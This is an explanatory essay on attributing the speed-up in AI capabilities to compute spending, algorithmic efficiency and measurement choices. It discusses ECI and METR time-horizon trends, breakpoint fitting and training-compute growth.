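# Attributing changes in the pace of AI progress to spending, algorithms and other causes

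## What it means to say that money or algorithms sped up AI

Attributing a change in the pace of AI progress means working out how much of it came from each input to AI development: money for computing hardware, better training methods, better data and the work of research staff. Much of the reasoning borrows from growth accounting, a long-standing practice in economics that splits a country's growth into a part that matches its growing stock of machines and workers, and a remainder that economists usually put down to technology. The answer matters for forecasts because shortages of electricity or capital would slow AI down if spending drives the pace, while a laboratory might keep making progress on the hardware it already has if better methods drive it.

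### From dollars to capability

The compute of a job is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A laboratory turns money into compute by buying or renting chips. How much compute a dollar buys depends on the hourly price of a chip, its top speed, and the fraction of that speed the job reaches in practice. Denain and Wu (2026) convert between FLOP and dollars this way in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For example, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, running at a quarter of its peak, performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs about 11 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, costs about $22 million. The speed, utilization and price in this example are all within the ranges they assume. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year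 since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of public data from the research institute Epoch AI.

Only part of the money goes into making new models. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, but that budget also has to serve ChatGPT users. Research compute is the part used for experiments and training. Training compute is a smaller part still, covering only the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of FLOP than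 of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier training runs (the largest at any given date) has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate and lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the inputs behind frontier progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw AI development as a graph with arrows from inputs to outputs. Research staff, experiments and, increasingly, AI models produce better training methods, which combine with data and training compute to produce capability. Capability brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Money therefore raises capability in more than one way, because it pays for larger training runs and also for the experiments that lead to better methods. The spending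 on experiments causes much of the difficulty in attributing progress to money or algorithms.

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. This factor usually includes improvements in data, because a cleaner training set also lets a model reach a given ability with less compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. So "algorithms" in "money or algorithms" tends to mean everything that reduces the compute needed for a given capability.

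Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method lets a laboratory do with 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 3 × 10²⁵, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵. The same Epoch AI essay describes a case that complicates this measure, distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks very efficient, but the large one had to be trained first, and distillation alone does not produce a model more capable than the original.

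All of this assumes that more compute improves capability at a predictable rate, and the evidence for that comes from findings known as scaling laws. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and their "loss" measures how far off the predictions are. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) summarises the finding by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) that loss falls as a power law of compute, data and the number of adjustable values in the model. Under a power law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by the same percentage whether a training run grows from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Steady improvement therefore requires exponentially larger training runs.

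### Two measures of capability

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for anyone, and ordinary benchmarks (standard tests with a score) wear out quickly, often within months, as models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They suppose that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope for how spread out its questions are in difficulty, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties at once; the first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models. The published form is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which by Epoch AI's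 description draws on 41 benchmarks. Its units are a matter of choice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (medium) at 150, and everything else falls into place around them.

The other metric is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, nearly all of them software work, ranging from one second to 30 hours. They ran AI models on the same tasks and calculated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days.

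The two metrics track each other fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, so a fixed gain in the score corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor. The score also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, according to the formula C = k log F + b, where C is the score, F is training compute, k is how much the score rises each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and b is the quality of the methods. Spending on training runs raises the score by increasing F, and better algorithms raise it by increasing b.

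A reasonable objection to all such scales is that modelling assumptions set their spacing. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as going from 85 to 100. If the objection holds, the speed-up that both metrics show in 2024 could be partly a shared artefact of measurement. Uneven spacing has little effect on a ranking of models but can seriously undermine a claim that a slope has changed.

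### Adding growth in logarithms

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 5x in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. The 5x is close to the measured trend, while the 3x is one estimate from a very wide range. How much of the 15x is due to money?

Subtraction gives no stable answer because the share of the gain credited to algorithms depends on which change is counted first. If more compute multiplies a starting total of 1 unit by 5, and better algorithms multiply it by 3, the total rises to 15, a gain of 14 units. When compute is counted first, it adds 4 units and algorithms add the other 10, or 71% of the gain. When algorithms are counted first, they add only 2 units, or 14%, and compute adds the other 12.

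Logarithms remove the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. The natural logs of 5 and 3 are 1.61 and 1.10, which add up to 2.71, the natural log of 15. Each factor's share of the total is the same in any base.

| Input | Growth in a year | Powers of ten | Doublings | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x | 0.70 | 2.3 | 59% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 0.48 | 1.6 | 41% |
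| Effective compute | 15x | 1.18 | 3.9 | 100% |

The shares are only as accurate as the inputs. The Epoch AI essay on software progress gives a best guess of 10x a year for efficiency gains, with a range from 2x to 50x. Using 10x instead of 3x reverses the result, giving compute 41% and algorithms 59%.

Real cases have the same weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grew roughly 10,000x from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about four years apart, and includes a further factor of about 80 for algorithmic efficiency. On a log scale, compute accounts for 68% of the combined gain and algorithms for 32%. But nobody measured the factor of 80 on those two models. It is an assumed 3x a year compounded over four years, so the split mostly repeats that assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms into a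 single rate of about 10x a year, which it presents as conservative. A combined rate like that is useful for extrapolation but doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### Explaining a speed, and explaining a change of speed

A share of growth is not a share of an acceleration. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a formula that makes the difference easy to see:

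growth in capability = elasticity × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

with all growth rates in logs. The elasticity is the percentage by which capability, here the time horizon, rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If compute grows 5x every year and efficiency 3x every year, and the elasticity holds still, capability grows at a constant rate for ever. Compute accounts for 59% of that growth and for none of any acceleration, because there isn't one.

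If the rate of capability growth doubles, which is about the speed-up that Ho and colleagues date to April 2024 (they get 1.95x), and the elasticity is unchanged, effective compute has to grow 15 × 15 = 225x a year. If training compute still grows 5x a year, efficiency growth must rise from 3x to 45x. Compute would then account for 30% of capability growth after the change, but none of the speed-up. If efficiency growth instead stays at 3x, compute has to grow 75x a year. Both numbers look enormous, which is some reason to take seriously the remaining possibility, that neither input sped up and the elasticity doubled. Each multiplication of effective compute would then add twice as much capability as before, which a new training method could make possible.

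An input that grows at a steady rate can contribute to an acceleration only if its effect changes. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of 5x a year to frontier training compute since 2020. A single rate fitted to six years can hide a change in growth, but if the fit is right, bigger training runs did not cause a speed-up in 2024 on their own. Spending on experiments could have followed a different trend.

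### Accounting and causation

The discussion so far covers how much of the measured growth matches the growth of each input, which is an accounting question. People who say that money sped up AI are normally making a causal claim, that the speed-up would have been smaller or would not have happened if spending had stayed on its old path. Nobody observes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened on that path.

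*Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) treats growth accounting as a preliminary step, most useful when the causes of growth in inputs are largely independent of the causes of technological change. In AI, these causes are clearly not independent.

A hypothetical laboratory's training compute grows 3x a year and its efficiency 2x, so its effective compute grows 6x. After the laboratory raises its budget, compute grows 5x a year, efficiency 3x and effective compute 15x. In logs, faster growth in compute accounts for 56% of the acceleration and faster growth in efficiency for 44%. This split covers all of the acceleration, but it doesn't show how much would have happened without the larger budget.

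The same measured numbers fit two different answers to how much of the speed-up the money explains. If the staff would have had their new ideas anyway, then without the larger budget compute would have grown 3x and efficiency 3x, so effective compute would have grown 9x. The money then explains 56% of the speed-up, as in the accounts. If the ideas instead came out of experiments that only the larger budget could pay for, then without it efficiency growth would have stayed at 2x and effective compute growth at 6x. There would have been no speed-up, so the money explains all of it.

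Better algorithms can also lead to more spending. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that when methods get more out of each chip, laboratories are likely to buy more chips. Part of the increase in spending would then be due to algorithms. If the effects of spending on algorithms and of algorithms on spending were both strong enough, holding back either one would have prevented the whole acceleration. Each would then have a causal share of 100%, for a total of 200%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also presents evidence that some methods help mainly at large scale, so a gain that the accounts credit to algorithms may depend on compute having grown.

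Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%, and he attributes 56% of the gains to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. The random assignment is good evidence that giving people newer models makes them faster. It is much weaker evidence for the split between compute and algorithms, because no one randomly assigned compute to the laboratories that built the models. His analysis also uses release date as a proxy for algorithmic progress, so the 44% includes the effect of anything else that improved over time.

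The Epoch AI essay on software progress gives an example of the missing evidence. Records of past models do not show how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day, so someone would have to train that model to find out.

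## Finding and dating a change in the rate of progress

Anyone who wants to explain why AI progress sped up has to show first that it did, and roughly when. The date matters because a cause has to come before its effect. A training method that laboratories first released in September 2024 can't easily explain an acceleration that began in April of that year.

### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest description of progress is a straight line through the scores of successive models:

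y = a + b × t

Here y is the score on a capability metric, t is the release date in years, and b is the number of points gained each year. The main alternative lets the line bend once:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The date τ is the breakpoint. Up to that date the last term is zero and the slope is b. After it, the term adds c points a year, so the slope is b + c. A computer tries many candidate dates, finds the best-fitting a, b and c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error (the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the actual scores).

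A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. In practice it nearly always fits slightly better, because some bend will usually fit part of the random scatter. This is overfitting, in which the curve follows the noise in past data and then predicts new data badly.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, guards against overfitting by charging for every fitted number:

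BIC = n × ln(E / n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, E the squared error and k the count of fitted numbers. Lower is better. The straight line has two fitted numbers and the bent line four. With 17 models the two extra numbers cost 5.7, so the bend has to cut the squared error by about 28% to pay for itself. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works the same way but charges a flat 2 per number.

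BIC's penalty for a breakpoint is probably too small, because it counts the date τ as one parameter even though fitting τ means searching thousands of dates. If the trend never bent, τ has no true value, and the search will pick the date where the noise looks most like a bend.

The other safeguard is out-of-sample prediction, in which researchers fit each curve to the early data only and check its forecasts against later models. Noise in the early data doesn't repeat, so a curve that fits that noise tends to forecast worse than a simpler one.

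### The April 2024 break in the ECI

In its first analysis, Epoch AI took ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tested 5,000 candidate dates for a change in pace, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.85 (the headline figure is a 90% acceleration).

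The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for the straight line. Epoch AI converts this gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are about 5.7 times as probable if the trend bent as if it did not. Someone who initially thought a straight line four times as likely as a bend would now favour the bend by about 1.4 to 1. This is real evidence for a bend, but a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced.

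Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples of 17 points from the same 17, allowing repeats, and refitted both lines each time. The bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. A similar exercise gave a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x for the speed-up, and one of 17 months for its date, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

Only six of the 17 records in the published scores precede the break, and four of those fall between December 2021 and March 2022. The next two years add only GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which score less than a point apart. The oldest scores are also the least certain. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104 with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that dropping the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, though it leaves even fewer points before the break.

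### Two dates for the same metric

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizon, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. This growth is measured on a log scale, so faster growth means a shorter doubling time.

Refitting the trend to the record-setting models in METR's data a few thousand times, leaving out a random fifth of them each time, changes the estimated date of the break. The median is late April 2024 (2024.31), and the middle half of the estimates lie between late February and early May. The 5th percentile is the start of 2023 (2023.00), and the 95th is mid-May 2024 (2024.36). Epoch AI's date for the same metric is about five months after the 95th percentile.

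The range from the refits therefore understates the full uncertainty, because any two refits share most of their data and can't show what would happen with a fresh set of models. Hinge dates are also generally unstable, especially when the two slopes are close, because moving the bend then changes the curve very little. Even for the ECI, where the slopes differ by 7 points a year, moving the break by a month shifts the later line by only 0.6 points, while the interval around a single model's score is often several points wide.

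METR's measurements are noisy too. According to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is clearly better. The essay concludes that METR's data show a trend over several years but not over short periods.

Kwa and colleagues have a partial answer to this. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if the tasks are too easy, all the horizons are too long, and the slope changes much less than any single horizon. They also found that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But they had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, because it was based on only seven models.

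### Four metrics and eight curves

A straight line is an easy rival to beat. If progress were accelerating smoothly, with no break at all, a bent line would still fit better than a straight one. Epoch AI acknowledged that its first analysis hadn't tested this, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
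| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | A jump and a change of slope |
| Bent line | A single breakpoint, kept only if BIC supports it | A sudden change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Acceleration at a constant percentage rate |
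| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The study applied the curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a metric from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

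Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, forecast the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated this until the data ran out. Before comparing results, Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure. It also checked whether dropping one model, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions of the data, would change which curve forecast best. Epoch AI counted a curve among the best if that curve forecast better than the overall best one in at least 5% of these trials. It calls this rule approximate rather than a formal test.

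Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so the study provides stronger evidence of an acceleration than of any particular shape of curve. Epoch AI cautions that the split isn't clean, because laboratories changed several things within the same few months.

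A jump in the scores can also shift the date of a hinge. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the record ECI score grew by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the two lines meet around February 2024. A bent line can't jump, so it has to start rising early to fit the higher scores, and the best-fitting bend will tend to fall between February and September 2024. The April 2024 date is in that range. The bend may therefore come some months before the event that caused it, which is a reason to be cautious about using the April date to rule out causes.

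The update also sorted the models by a fairly crude rule. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two groups overlap for less than six months, so the comparison is partly between an earlier and a later period.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest break in the trend could easily go unnoticed.

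Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating metrics lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

### How measurement choices create or hide a break

The choice of scale can create an apparent break in a trend. A time horizon that starts at 10 minutes and doubles every six months grows by 10 minutes in the first half-year and by 160 minutes in the fifth. Fitting a hinge to the minutes will show a sharp acceleration late in the series, although the doubling time never changed and the series is a straight line on a log scale.

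More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. If the best model inside the laboratories improves by a steady 10 points a year, the best public score trails it by an average of 5 points with yearly releases and about 0.4 with monthly releases. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds about 4.6 points of apparent progress to a chart of the best available model. Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing a line between consecutive records instead of holding the score flat until the next release.

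Another drawback of keeping only record-setting models is that when a model sets a record through a lucky measurement, a slightly better model released later can be left out. Epoch AI therefore also ran the analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set records. Its broad conclusions held for every way it prepared the data.

Changing the test can change the trend even when no model has changed. In January, METR (2026) replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 of its 33 models again. The doubling times below show the difference:

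| Models released | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter in later periods under both suites, which agrees with the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The 2019 row shows almost no difference partly because METR reused its old values for the oldest models in both columns. But the new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

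In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistics that had also steepened the trend. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The fit had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, and a shallower curve can match that record only if its 50% point moves towards longer tasks. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, the 50% point moves towards shorter ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

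The doubling times in the table predate this correction, so they are probably a little too short. The effect is small because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled between six and seven times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

Other choices have larger effects on individual models. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a horizon of just under 12 hours on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR also tried changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few odd failures on easy tasks had been making the fitted curve shallower. Most reasonable alternatives to METR's method lower the horizons of recent models, though the lower estimates generally stay inside the published intervals. If the newest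 horizons are somewhat too high, they make recent progress look somewhat faster than it is.

### Curves that level off

The same data can also support a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Such a curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

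Their S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to horizons in minutes while METR fitted its line to logarithms, and they scored both in minutes. Scoring in minutes means the early years of the trend have almost no effect on the error. A 10% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten adds less than 0.1.

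They also proposed a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. They show mathematically that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time and then flatten when the last one does. Their fit puts the inflection for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. If this model is right, the steep recent growth comes from a single new technique and will fade unless another arrives. They present the model as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, and say that whether to expect another breakthrough has to be judged from knowledge of the field rather than from the curve.

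Later measurements have ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the record horizon was around 100 minutes, implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than three times that. The largest single reduction METR discusses, a 60% cut for errors in estimated task lengths, would still leave it at nearly five hours.

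The two-part model is much harder to test. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fall below it, but by then METR's tasks were too short to show which forecast was right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR objects to S-curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

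## Breaking growth in compute into its parts

People who credit money for the 2024 acceleration usually point to rising budgets. A bigger budget helps a model mostly by buying more compute, but training compute can also grow on a flat budget when chips get cheaper or a laboratory moves money from experiments to the final run. Finding out how much money contributed therefore requires splitting the growth in compute into parts.

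### Two identities

An identity is an equation that holds by definition. One for training compute counts money:

training compute = spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × share spent on the final run

The other counts hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilization (the fraction of peak speed reached)

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how the two fit together. OpenAI has not published the details of the training run, so Epoch AI estimated them, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Suppose the true figures were 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2. With a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and the commonly assumed utilization of 30%, the hardware identity gives about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

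The same run takes 173 million chip-hours and costs about $346 million, or 5% of the roughly $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. At 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that cost again gives a total of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two answers have to agree because they share the same assumptions. Having both is still useful because they draw on different evidence. For example, a leaked budget can help when nobody has seen the cluster. The uncertainty is still large. Taking the low end of all three ranges gives a cost of $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion, though either extreme is very unlikely.

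### A year of growth in logarithms

Epoch AI puts the growth in the cost of frontier training runs at 3.5x a year. Its figure for chip performance per dollar, 1.49x a year, can stand in for growth in FLOP per dollar. Taking logs gives each part's share:

| Part | Growth in a year | Natural log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | 3.5x | 1.25 | 76% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49x | 0.40 | 24% |
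| Training compute | 5.2x | 1.65 | 100% |

About three quarters of the growth comes from spending more on the run and a quarter from cheaper operations. Together they give 5.2x, close to the measured 5x, although the two rates cover different periods. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in chip performance per dollar is 1.36x to 1.66x, which puts the share due to cheaper operations between 20% and 29%. That rate is based on chips' theoretical peak speed and purchase price, so laboratories that rent chips and run them well below peak may have seen a different rate.

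The average also covers two different periods. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which first appear in Epoch AI's sales data in late 2024. If training compute had grown 5x a year throughout, cheaper operations would explain 4% of the growth in the slow period and 43% in the fast one. Cheaper operations therefore do little to explain an acceleration that began in spring 2024.

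The cost of the final run is the total compute budget times the share of it that the run takes. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending grows 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. If a laboratory triples its budget each year while the cost of its final run grows 3.5x, the run's share has to grow by 17% a year. Training runs can outgrow budgets this way for a while, but the share can't pass 100%.

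The hardware identity divides the same growth differently. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters have probably been the main driver since 2018, with longer runs and better chips also contributing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for frontier runs grows about 2.4x a year. Dividing 5x by 2.4x leaves about 2.1x a year, which would have to come mainly from longer runs. In logs, more computing power accounts for 54% of the growth and the remainder for 46%. A four-month run that doubled in length every year would last 16 months after two years, so growth from longer runs will probably end soon.

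### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI is the source of nearly all the growth rates that people quote for compute, and the rates differ because they cover different things:

| Quantity | Growth in a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5x | FLOP in the largest language-model runs since 2020 |
| Frontier training cost | 3.5x | Dollars for those runs |
| Computing power in frontier runs | 2.4x | Speed of the hardware, leaving out how long it runs |
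| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Computing power of new chips worldwide since 2024, for every use |
| Largest data centre | 3.3x | Computing power at a single site since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4x | Research, training and serving customers, 2023 to 2025 |

The rate for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI, which found that the record was doubling every seven months. It is faster than the rate for chips sold because developers have been putting a growing share of the world's chips in one place. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor report that cites Epoch AI, gives an earlier figure for leading AI supercomputers of 2.5x growth a year from 2019 to 2025, the product of 1.6x from more chips per machine and 1.6x from faster chips.

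Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity of the data centres the company rents. It converts 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 into the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million. Power capacity roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

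Growth in chips sold was much faster in 2023, at about 6x, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply raised demand for Nvidia's H100. This surge is the clearest change of pace in the compute data. It came before the April 2024 break and could have contributed to it if new chips led to new models within about a year. Epoch AI also sees hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

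Older estimates of growth in training compute are close to the current one. Epoch AI found growth of about 4x a year for notable models from 2010 to 2022, and in 2024 it recommended a range of 4x to 5x. These averages show no sudden jump in training compute around 2024.

### Capital spending

The big cloud companies report their capital spending every quarter, but it is only a rough measure of the money going into AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that it would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, but noted that some of this pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Chips are also only part of the cost of a new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, and that servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership.

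Most AI chips are used for something other than training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and serves Google's own models. By outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips, so the chips they train on are counted in other companies' capital spending, often from an earlier year.

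Capital spending also grows too slowly to stand in for frontier training compute. It has risen about 70% a year, and with chips improving 1.49x a year, it would buy about 2.5x as much computing power each year, the same as the rate for chips sold. Frontier training compute has grown twice as fast. Using capital spending as a proxy would therefore underestimate the growth in compute and attribute the difference to algorithms.

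### Experiments, final runs and customers

The money identity requires the share spent on final runs, which laboratories almost never publish. The best evidence for a leading laboratory is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving customers, and $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion. It then combined research and training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

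On these figures, serving customers took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending, final runs took about 7%, and experiments and other research took the remaining two thirds. The company could have tripled its spending on final runs that year without raising its compute budget, by cutting experiments and other research by a little over a fifth.

The estimate has several weak points. The budget figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. If OpenAI spread the research bill over four years instead of two, research and training together cost $7 billion and final runs were 7% of that, instead of the 9.6% that Denain and Wu report. The estimate for OpenAI's first reasoning models ranges from 1% to 30% of the compute used for the model each was built on. But final runs would be a small share of research and training spending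 under any of these assumptions.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models. By that estimate, research and training made up 60% of its compute spending, compared with 74% at OpenAI in 2024. Part of the difference may come from accounting. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute when customers use its models through a partner such as Amazon, whereas OpenAI did not pay for such compute before 2026.

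The OpenAI breakdown covers only one year, which is a bigger problem for explaining the 2024 acceleration. It can't show whether the share going to final runs was rising or falling when capabilities began to improve faster.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably used less than GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes final training runs, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

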